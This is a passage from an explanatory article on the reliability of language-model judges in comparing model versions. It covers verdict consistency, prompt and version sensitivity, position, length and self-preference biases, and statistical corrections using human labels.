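The company in the example could reduce the standard error to 1.5 points without writing new tasks by running each version four times. If B still led by 3 points after the extra runs, its lead would pass the usual threshold. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points, the company would need at least 200 more tasks, however many times it ran the 500 it has.

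## How consistent is a language model that grades answers?

A judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, because it is a language model and chooses its words partly at random, whereas the program tests in the invented example should give the same verdict whenever they run on the same code. The judge's inconsistency is part of the variation between runs discussed above, and a developer can measure it separately by grading the same answers repeatedly.

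### Marking one answer or picking the better of two

A judge receives a prompt with the user's question, one or two answers, and instructions for grading. It usually writes a short explanation followed by a verdict, which a program then extracts. In pointwise judging, the judge grades one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10, and the developer compares the two versions' average scores. In pairwise judging, it compares the two versions' answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Version B's win rate is the share of questions on which its answer wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win.

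A judge model's reply sometimes contains no readable verdict. In an early trial reported in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), this happened in about 24% of replies from one judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently because the model had started repeating itself and run out of space. Requiring replies in a fixed format removed nearly all of these failures.

For pairwise verdicts, the flip rate measures inconsistency. If a judge compares the same two answers $N$ times and its most common verdict comes up $n_{\max}$ times, then

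$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{n_{\max}}{N}.$$

A judge that picks B in 43 of 50 repeats has a flip rate of 14%. The rate cannot exceed 50% when there are only two possible verdicts, but it can reach 67% if the judge can also declare a tie.

For marks, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers, as opposed to the judge giving the same answer different marks:

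$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeats}}}.$$

It is 1 if every repeat gives the same mark, and 0.5 if half of the variation is noise.

### Fifty verdicts on the same answers

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured both quantities for two small OpenAI models used as judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The test had 29 questions, from coding and mathematics to ethics and role-play, each with two fixed answers. Each judge compared the two answers to each question 50 times and also graded every answer 50 times.

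The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but the judges hardly ever changed their verdict on about half of the questions, while 28% of the questions had flip rates above 20%. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate was 56%, so its most common verdict came up in fewer than half of the repeats.

The marks were noisy too. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated marks for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on the ten-point scale, so a single mark has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. If one answer gets a 9 and another gets an 8, that is therefore weak evidence that the first is better.

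These figures probably overstate the inconsistency in a typical comparison. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers that were close in quality, with average marks of 9.3 and 9.4. This makes the pairwise choice hard. It also lowers the intraclass correlation, because when all the answers are good, less of the variation in marks comes from real differences in quality. The order of the two answers changed at random between repeats, so some flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. The study used only 29 questions and two small judges from one provider, so it can't establish how inconsistent judges are in general.

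The two methods of judging also seemed to conflict. The average marks of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the same judges regularly picked a winner when asked to choose between the answers. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice exaggerates tiny differences. Marks crowded near the top of the scale may instead hide small differences that a direct comparison reveals. Anand's results support this second explanation, because picking the better answer separated systems more reliably than marking did.

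### How many votes settle a verdict?

The obvious remedy is to ask the judge several times and take the majority. If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, and each vote were independent and either for or against the judge's usual verdict, a majority of three would match that verdict with probability

$$0.864^3 + 3 \times 0.864^2 \times 0.136 = 0.95.$$

In Yagubyan's data, reaching 95% on average took 11 votes, because the flips were concentrated on particular questions. Three votes were enough for the 14 questions with flip rates below 10%. The other 15 questions needed 15 votes to reach 90%, and more than 50 to reach 95%. Giving every question the same number of votes is therefore wasteful. Yagubyan suggests a first round of 5 to 10 votes, followed by 20 to 50 on the questions where those votes split.

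A majority vote shows what a judge usually decides, which may still be wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, each with a known correct choice. A small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, chose correctly 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five votes, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

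The reason is that its errors were correlated. Let $q$ be the chance that a single vote on a given pair is correct, and $p$ the average of $q$ over all pairs. The correlation between two votes on the same pair is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)}.$$

For the Qwen3 judges, $\rho$ was between 0.94 and 0.97. When $\rho$ is that close to 1, $q$ is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every pair. The judge gets some pairs right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, so taking more votes rarely changes the result. The four judges from another developer, MiniMax, had a $\rho$ of around 0.7, so voting could help them more, but still not much.

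Setting the judge's temperature to zero is a cheaper way to reduce flips. In Yagubyan's test, it cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Lowering the temperature is safer for the judge than for the version under test, provided the judge's standard stays the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that the standard did stay the same for 11 judges of student essays, whose average marks changed by at most 9 points out of 1,000 when the temperature fell from 0.7 to zero.

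### Many flips, same winner

In a pilot, Ayyagari used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge to compare two other Google models' answers to 50 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Chatbot Arena questions. Ayyagari ran the comparison ten times, with the judge's version fixed and its temperature at zero. When the runs were compared two at a time, 6.4% of the verdicts differed, but the same model won overall in all ten runs.

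That 6.4% is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is higher than the flip rate defined above. If one run in ten differs from the rest on an item, the flip rate is 10%, but 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, which is 20%. Converted to a flip rate, the pilot's figure is roughly 4%.

The full experiment used four judges, ten candidate models and three benchmarks, again with ten runs each. On Arena-Hard, the disagreement between runs was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark with 805 prompts, the disagreement for Sonnet 4.5 was 9.7%. These figures may be too low, since the service could have returned some stored replies, as happened in Anand's study. Both benchmarks compare each candidate with a fixed baseline model. No candidate switched between beating the baseline and losing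 to it under any judge.

Verdicts can flip often without changing the winner because flips go in both directions and largely cancel in an average. A verdict with a flip rate of 13.6% has a variance of $0.136 \times 0.864 = 0.1175$. If flips on different questions are independent, they contribute a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1175}{500}} = 0.015$$

to a win rate over 500 questions, or 1.5 points. When two versions are evenly matched, the total standard error of the win rate is 2.2 points, which already includes the judge's share. A perfectly consistent judge would reduce it to 1.6 points. On a test of 50 questions, the judge's share alone would be 4.8 points.

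Yagubyan's paper warns to expect about 14 wrong outcomes in a benchmark of 100 questions. By the same reasoning, these typically move the win rate by only 3.4 points, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel. A developer who needs only the overall win rate also doesn't need to settle every question with 11 votes.

Random flips also pull the win rate towards 50%, and averaging does not remove this effect. If the judge's usual verdict favours B on 60% of the questions and 13.6% of verdicts flip regardless of which version is ahead, B's expected win rate is $0.6 \times 0.864 + 0.4 \times 0.136 = 57.3\%$. B's lead over A shrinks by about a quarter, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

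Inconsistent grading can reverse the ranking of two models with close scores. On AlpacaEval 2, two of Meta's Llama models had win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% against the baseline. Gemini's disagreement rate on this benchmark was 5.3%, and with two possible verdicts, the variance of a single verdict is half the disagreement rate. The standard error of the difference between two such win rates is therefore about 0.8 points, so a lead of 0.3 points should reverse in about 36% of runs. In the experiment, it reversed in four of ten runs. Two versions of one model will often have win rates about this close.

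Noisier judges also changed which models ranked at the top. On Arena-Hard, the three models that Sonnet 4.5 ranked highest differed in more than half of the comparisons between runs. But the choice of prompts usually added more uncertainty to the rankings than the judge's inconsistency did. In Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models were too close to separate, and the number would still have been six with a perfectly consistent judge.

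### The wording of the grading prompt

A developer who rewords the instructions to a judge may change its verdicts without meaning to. Yagubyan wrote a second grading prompt that asked for the same thing in different words and tried it on ten of the questions with two judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Some of these changes would have happened even with the original wording, because each majority was based on only 20 votes and the result on a close question can vary by chance.

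*JudgeSense* (2026) separates the effect of rewording a prompt from a judge's ordinary variation between runs. It compares how well each judge's grades agree when the prompt is reworded with how well they agree when the identical prompt is repeated. The test covered 25 judges from six providers and 880 items. Rewording reduced agreement on all four grading tasks, and on two of them the drop exceeded the threshold set for a practically meaningful effect. Judges were least stable on the task that required marks on an ordered scale. Within a model family, larger judges were not reliably more stable.

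Even trivial edits to the prompt can affect how a model grades. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) added typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the prompts of seven judges. They used a statistical model from exam design to estimate each answer's underlying quality and how each version of the prompt turns quality into marks. If the wording makes no difference, answers that receive the same mark should vary in quality by the same amount under every version. The researchers accepted a difference of up to 10% in this amount between versions. When the judges marked the fluency of summaries, the difference was 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-4o-mini. No judge met the researchers' standards on every criterion.

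More detailed instructions generally reduced the variation. When GPT-4o graded how natural a dialogue sounded, they cut its variation from 28% to 10%, and also asking it to reason step by step cut that to 1%. But asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step raised its variation from 21% to 47%, so a developer has to test a prompt with the model that will do the grading.

The layout of answers also affects how judges grade them. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) found that on most of its benchmarks, extra spaces, blank lines and indentation affected judges' grading more than paraphrasing the whole answer did. Judges were also less robust when marking essays from 1 to 6 than when giving yes-or-no verdicts. The tests used only 10 to 16 items per benchmark, so the ranking of these effects is uncertain. Still, a candidate could gain or lose verdicts just because it formats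 its answers differently.

### Different judges, different standards

Running one judge repeatedly doesn't show whether another judge would reach the same verdicts. The majority verdicts of Yagubyan's two judges matched on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. Cohen's kappa was 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compared the variation in one judge's repeated grades with the variation between judges. GPT-4o mini graded 200 samples per task ten times. To compare judges, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3, each from a different provider, graded 200 samples for each measure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was about 0.05 for repeated grades from one judge and 0.10 to 0.22 between judges, which is two to four times as large.

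The judges ranked the answers differently, so they differed in more than general strictness. When grading whether an answer was faithful to a source text, GPT-4o mini rejected answers unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, while Llama accepted answers if the link could be inferred. More votes from either judge would only confirm how that judge applies the instructions.

If judges differ only in strictness, the difference cancels out when the same judge grades both versions. In Sunkavalli's study, 12 judges marked 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge marked 30 points above the human marks and the harshest 189 points below, but all 12 judges' marks had correlations with the human marks between 0.47 and 0.56.

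Disagreement between judges about which answers are better can change how models rank. In Ayyagari's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 13 of the 45 pairs of models on Arena-Hard in opposite orders, although some of this may be because the experiment cut long answers short. Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight in every run with every judge. A model's lead may therefore depend on the choice of judge even if it holds in ten runs with one judge.

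### When the judge changes between two comparisons

Suppose a developer graded version A in June and version B in September, and the judge's provider released a new model in between. The two judges' systematic errors, $b_{\text{old}}$ and $b_{\text{new}}$, then no longer cancel. The difference in scores includes $b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}}$, which can be larger than any plausible improvement. Sunkavalli measured it for five changes of judge, each time on the same essays:

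| Old judge | New judge | Change in average mark (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a developer had switched the judge from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between grading two groups of equally good essays, the second group would have appeared 133 points worse. The developer could not have guessed the direction of the change, because two successive Sonnet updates moved the marks in opposite directions.

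Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether newer versions of models that grade answers are generally harsher. They had old and new versions grade the same research proposals, using models with public parameters so that nothing else could change unnoticed. The newer versions were not generally harsher, and the three updates they studied went wrong in different ways.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, on weak and strong proposals alike. Google's Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on proposals that human reviewers had rated low and more lenient on those they had rated high. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same mark, although it still wrote specific comments on each one and, when asked only to list defects, still found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt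 restored some of the variation in its marks.

For a developer who picks the best candidates by mark, the candidates' order matters more than their average mark. The Mistral update replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but repeating the grading without an update would have replaced about 45%, because the marks were so noisy or so often tied. The Gemma update replaced 39%, compared with about 4% for a repeat, which is clearer evidence that a new version can reorder the candidates.

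Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new judge goes into use. Under their rule, the developer should not use the judge if more than half of its marks are the same or if it hardly separates good items from bad. If the order of the items has changed more than it does when one version grades twice, the developer should grade everything again or keep the old judge. If only the average has moved, correcting the marks may be enough. They set these thresholds after seeing most of their data, though the rule gave sensible diagnoses on two later updates. For one of those updates, the small audit underestimated the change in strictness. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the 48 audit items and by 0.73 on the larger collection.

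Correcting old marks by formula saves work. On 100 essays with human marks, Sunkavalli calibrated both judges and removed the false 133-point decline on average, with a typical remaining error of 6.6 points. But a formula that maps old marks to new ones gives the same result to every answer that had the same old mark, even if the new judge would mark them differently. In Zhang and Yang's data, the best straight-line correction explained less than 8% of the variation in the difference between each proposal's old and new marks.

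The safer course is to regrade A's stored answers with the new judge. Suppose the old judge gave A an average of 70 out of 100 and the new one gives B 64, so B appears six points worse. If the new judge gives A's stored answers 58, B is six points ahead. Both scores now contain the same $b_{\text{new}}$, and the developer can compare them task by task.

Regrading makes the comparison fair by the new judge's standard, but that standard is not necessarily better. Yang and colleagues tested successive MiniMax releases as judges on four datasets and found no reliable gain in accuracy from one release to the next. If the old and new judges disagree about whether B beats A, the developer needs human verdicts on a sample of the answers to decide which judge is right.

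### Noticing a change that nobody announced

A judge accessed over the internet can change without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to detect this with anchors, a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. At regular intervals, the current judge marks an anchor again. Changes to the product can't affect these stored answers, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones means the judge has changed.

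The difficulty is that frequent checks create many opportunities for false alarms. When Li repeated an ordinary 5% significance test after every new mark, it raised an alarm in 75% of the simulated periods in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. Let $g_i$ be the gap on the $i$-th check, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $g_0$ its average at the start. An imaginary stake of 1 grows or shrinks with each check:

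$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \lambda_i (g_0 - g_i)\bigr).$$

The size of each bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier results. If the judge has not changed, each factor averages 1, and the chance that $W_n$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks. If the judge has become harsher, $g_i$ tends to fall below $g_0$ and $W_n$ grows. A second series of bets with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge. Running both series requires a higher threshold. The method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 trial runs.

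Smaller changes take more anchors to detect. In Sunkavalli's data, marking 20 essays with both versions gave at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays.

Sunkavalli also lost a judge partway through the study, when Amazon's cloud service blocked access to Claude Sonnet 4. The model had marked the Portuguese essays but not the English ones. A developer who loses a judge this way can have another one grade both versions, but must first run the incumbent again if they stored only its scores and not its answers.

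## Can a grading model favour the worse version?

A grading model can give the same verdict every time and still prefer the worse version. Whether it does depends on how its mistakes are distributed between the two versions.

### Passing wrong answers and failing right ones

Suppose the judge passes or fails each answer, and careful human graders could establish which answers are really right. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of right answers that it passes. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a share $\theta$ of a version's answers is right, the judge will on average pass a share

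$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

The first term is the right answers that the judge passes, and the second is the wrong answers that slip through. Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives

$$p = J\theta + (1-q_0), \qquad J = q_1 + q_0 - 1.$$

$J$, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. If the judge has the same $q_1$ and $q_0$ for both versions, the term $1-q_0$ cancels out of the comparison:

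$$p_B - p_A = J(\theta_B - \theta_A).$$

If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, they therefore only shrink the measured difference. A judge with a $J$ of 0.7 turns a true gap of 2 points into 1.4, and the better version still scores higher if the test is large enough. Random flips at a rate of 13.6% on right and wrong answers alike give a $J$ of 0.73, which is why they shrank B's lead by about a quarter in the earlier calculation.

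Unequal errors can reverse the order. Suppose the company also tests the written advice that its programming assistant gives, and here version A is right 70% of the time and version B 68%. The judge passes 90% of the right answers from both. It also passes 20% of A's wrong answers and 30% of B's, perhaps because B's mistakes sound more convincing. Then

$$p_A = 0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 69.0\%,$$
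$$p_B = 0.68 \times 0.90 + 0.32 \times 0.30 = 70.8\%.$$

A company that goes by these scores will replace A with B, which is a false promotion. The difference between their scores has two parts. B's true deficit of 2 points, multiplied by A's $J$ of 0.7, contributes −1.4 points. The extra 10% of B's wrong answers that the judge passes contributes $0.32 \times 10 = 3.2$ points. A gap of only 4.4 points between the judge's specificities on A and B would have cancelled A's advantage. Adding tasks would make the company more confident in the wrong choice. On about 5,000 tasks, B's false lead would be statistically significant at the usual threshold even without pairing.

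*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) states that, for any pair of error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel at one true score, $(1-q_0)/(2-q_0-q_1)$. The judge overrates a version whose true score is below that point and underrates one whose true score is above it. The point is 67% for A's error rates and 75% for B's. A's true score is above its point and B's is below, so the judge marks A down and B up.

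Developers often justify trusting a judge by how often it agrees with people. In this example, the judge agrees with people on 87% of A's answers and 84% of B's, which would reassure most teams. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with an agreement rate of $r$ can misstate a score by up to $1-r$ in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the right order only if two models' scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. At 87% agreement that is 26 points, and a two-point difference would require more than 99% agreement.

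### The order and length of the answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) is an early source for three of the usual causes of unequal errors: the position of an answer in the prompt, its length, and whether the judge wrote it.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of position by having judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with every pair shown in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% when the judge was Google's Gemma 2. A judge choosing at random would change its choice half the time, so a higher rate has to come from a bias towards one position. Overall, the judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. With judges like these, a developer who always listed the current version's answer first would see it beat an equally good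 new version in about three comparisons out of four.

The standard remedy is to show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and count a split verdict as a tie. This cancels the effect of order, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on those questions. When half the verdicts are ties, a true improvement is harder to detect. The judges in this experiment were compressed models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

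Length affects pointwise marks as well as pairwise choices. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked at work, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written them. With the question, judge, author and position controlled for, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. A grading model might therefore favour a candidate whose only change is a line in its prompt asking for fuller answers.

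It is less clear that the gain would be an error, since a longer medical answer may also be more complete. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between length and human score on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries scored by people. Adjusting the judge's verdicts for length there reduced the share of the best summaries recovered from 0.52 to 0.43. The adjustment helps only where the judge favours longer text and people don't, and a developer can't find that out without asking some people.

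Some superficial biases seem to be fading. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested judges on seven types of bias, and its strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, already scored above 0.95 on three of them, including formatting. Asking a judge to criticise its own verdict for a named bias and then decide again usually improved accuracy on the others, but this method can only address biases the developer has thought to name.

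### A judge's own answers

A judge that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the whole panel of judges also ranked it first by a wide margin. To separate quality from favouritism, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer received from the other seven judges. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smaller of the two Qwen models. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the average gap slightly, so hiding the names does not remove the bias.

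This measure has no independent standard of quality because Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review. When a model and the rest of the panel disagree about that model's answer, the panel might be wrong. But it would be odd if all eight models happened to be better at judging their own answers than other answers.

Judges also favour models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, no judge graded its own answers, but each supported the candidate from its own family more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. When different judges' support for the same candidate was compared, Qwen and Yi, both Chinese families, had the same bias of 7.6 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others misleadingly made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mostly because Qwen's answers were better. Awuni and colleagues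 also found that judges favour text they find predictable. On average, a judge gave each token of an answer from its own family about twice the probability it gave each token of an answer from another family, and accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured the kind of favouritism that caused the reversal in the example. They used tasks where a program can check the answers, and looked only at answers that had failed. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. In the example, B's rate of 30% and A's rate of 20% give a ratio of 1.5.

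On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the ratio was 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so a judge can be very accurate on average and still judge its own mistakes poorly. The effect was much weaker on IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Most ratios were only slightly above 1, and only two of the twelve were statistically significant. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark where the majority verdict of five judges was treated as correct, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

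### Favouritism or shared ignorance?

A model that gets a question wrong is also poorly equipped to grade other answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this explains most of what earlier studies called self-preference. They took questions on which the grading model had given the worse answer and recorded how strongly it preferred that answer to the better one. Then they replaced its answer with an equally wrong one from another model. The grading model preferred the other model's wrong answer nearly as strongly. Across four earlier experiments, which they repeated with older models, this effect accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

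Some of the bias remained. On MMLU, the largest Qwen 2.5 model assigned a probability of 62% to its own wrong answers, 19 points more than it assigned to other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the bias exists but that researchers have attributed it to the wrong models.

A judge's ignorance can mislead a developer choosing between versions as much as its favouritism can. The judge will pass more of a version's mistakes if they fall on questions that it can't answer either. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme case, in which each question has two possible answers and the judge grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. The judge answers 80% of the questions correctly. Two better models also get all of those right, but one is right on 85% of questions overall and the other on 90%. When a model makes the same mistake as the judge, the judge marks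 it correct. This happens on 15% of questions for the first model and 10% for the second, so the first scores 95% and the second 90%. The better model scores lower because it is marked wrong more often for correct answers that the judge got wrong. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B graded the ten best models on MMLU in this way and got their order badly wrong, although 79% of its own answers were correct.

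If A and B are closely related, most of a judge's preference for their family should apply to both and cancel out. It won't cancel out if B switches to an underlying model from the judge's family, or if the developer trained B on text the judge generated. The latter is common because strong models are a cheap source of training examples. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a judge's self-preference depends on the style of the answers and on the data used in the later stages of the judge's training.

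Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such training directly in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a copy of a small model on each set of answers, so that each copy had a different teacher, and then had the teachers judge the copies against each other. For a pair of copies, the leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate when judged by its own teacher exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, averaged over the two copies. The score on Arena-Hard was 28.7% for the copies of Mistral 7B taught by GPT-4o and Gemini. If two copies were evenly matched overall, that score would mean each had a win rate of 64% when judged by its own teacher and 36% when judged by the other's.

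The score was close to zero for the copies taught by GPT-4o and Llama, whichever of the two small models Li and colleagues trained. Leakage therefore depends on the teachers, and these were all 2024 models, so a developer can't assume it will be a particular size. Leakage also grew with the share of the training data that came from the teacher.

Adding judges from other companies reduces these effects. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of judges from five families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, though some bias remained. Awuni and colleagues also found that changing which families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes, compared with a balanced panel.

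### Correcting the score with human labels

Instead of trying to remove each bias from the judge, a developer can measure its errors and correct the score. People label a random sample of a version's answers as right or wrong, and the judge grades the same sample. The developer can then estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$, and from them $J$, and solve the formula for $\theta$:

$$\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}.$$

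This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it gives $(0.690 - 0.2)/0.7 = 70\%$ for A and $(0.708 - 0.3)/0.6 = 68\%$ for B, which correctly ranks A above B.

These results assume that the developer knows the error rates exactly. If people have labelled $m_1$ right and $m_0$ wrong answers, and the judge has graded $n$ others, Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

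$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{RG}) = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

The judge can grade as many answers as the developer likes, which removes the first term in the brackets but not the other two. Dividing by $J^2$ magnifies all three. The labelled answers don't have to include right and wrong ones in their natural proportion. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, with about ten answers of each kind, to find the split that gives the narrowest interval.

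Prediction-powered inference works differently. It takes the judge's average and subtracts its average error on the labelled sample. If people marked a share $\bar Y$ of the labelled answers right, and the judge passed a share $\hat p_{\text{labelled}}$ of the same answers, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{PPI} = \hat p - (\hat p_{\text{labelled}} - \bar Y).$$

On A's labelled answers, the judge would on average pass 1 point too few, so A's score rises from 69% to 70%. On B's it would pass 2.8 points too many, so B's falls to 68%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead and lets the judge adjust them:

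$$\hat\theta_{PPI++} = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{labelled}}).$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the human verdicts. For a useless judge, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate comes almost entirely from the human labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Rogan-Gladen uses the labels only to learn about the judge, although they are also direct evidence about the version. The difference is large in the example. Suppose people label 200 answers from each version, and the judge grades another 5,000 from each. The standard errors, in points and without pairing, are then:

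| Method | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

With 200 labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the labels alone and ignoring the judge. The corrections remove the false lead for B, but they can't show that A is better, because none of the methods can detect a true gap of 2 points with so few labels. Labelling both versions' answers to the same tasks would usually help.

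### One calibration for two versions

Labelling a new sample for every candidate is expensive, and Rogan-Gladen seems to offer a way round it. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ belong to the judge alone, a developer can measure them once on the incumbent's answers and reuse them for every candidate. But when both versions share the same error rates, the corrected difference simplifies to

$$\hat\theta_B - \hat\theta_A = \frac{\hat p_B - \hat p_A}{\hat J}.$$

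This has the same sign as the raw difference for any judge better than chance, so a shared calibration cannot correct a reversal, and it makes the false lead larger. In the example, using A's error rates to correct both versions would increase B's false lead from 1.8 points to 2.6.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real models. Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with a known answer key. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. A third of the questions served for calibration. In the shared design, the labels came only from Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the incumbent and Gemma a new candidate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points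 with 95% intervals, were:

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

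In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The judge, Mistral Large, had passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also got the order wrong, with a shared estimate of −21.8 points, so evidently a judge doesn't always favour a model from its own family.

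Separate labels removed the confident error, but the Rogan-Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the sign right, but its interval missed the true value. With $J$ so low, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled questions, where the gap between the models may have been larger than on the rest.

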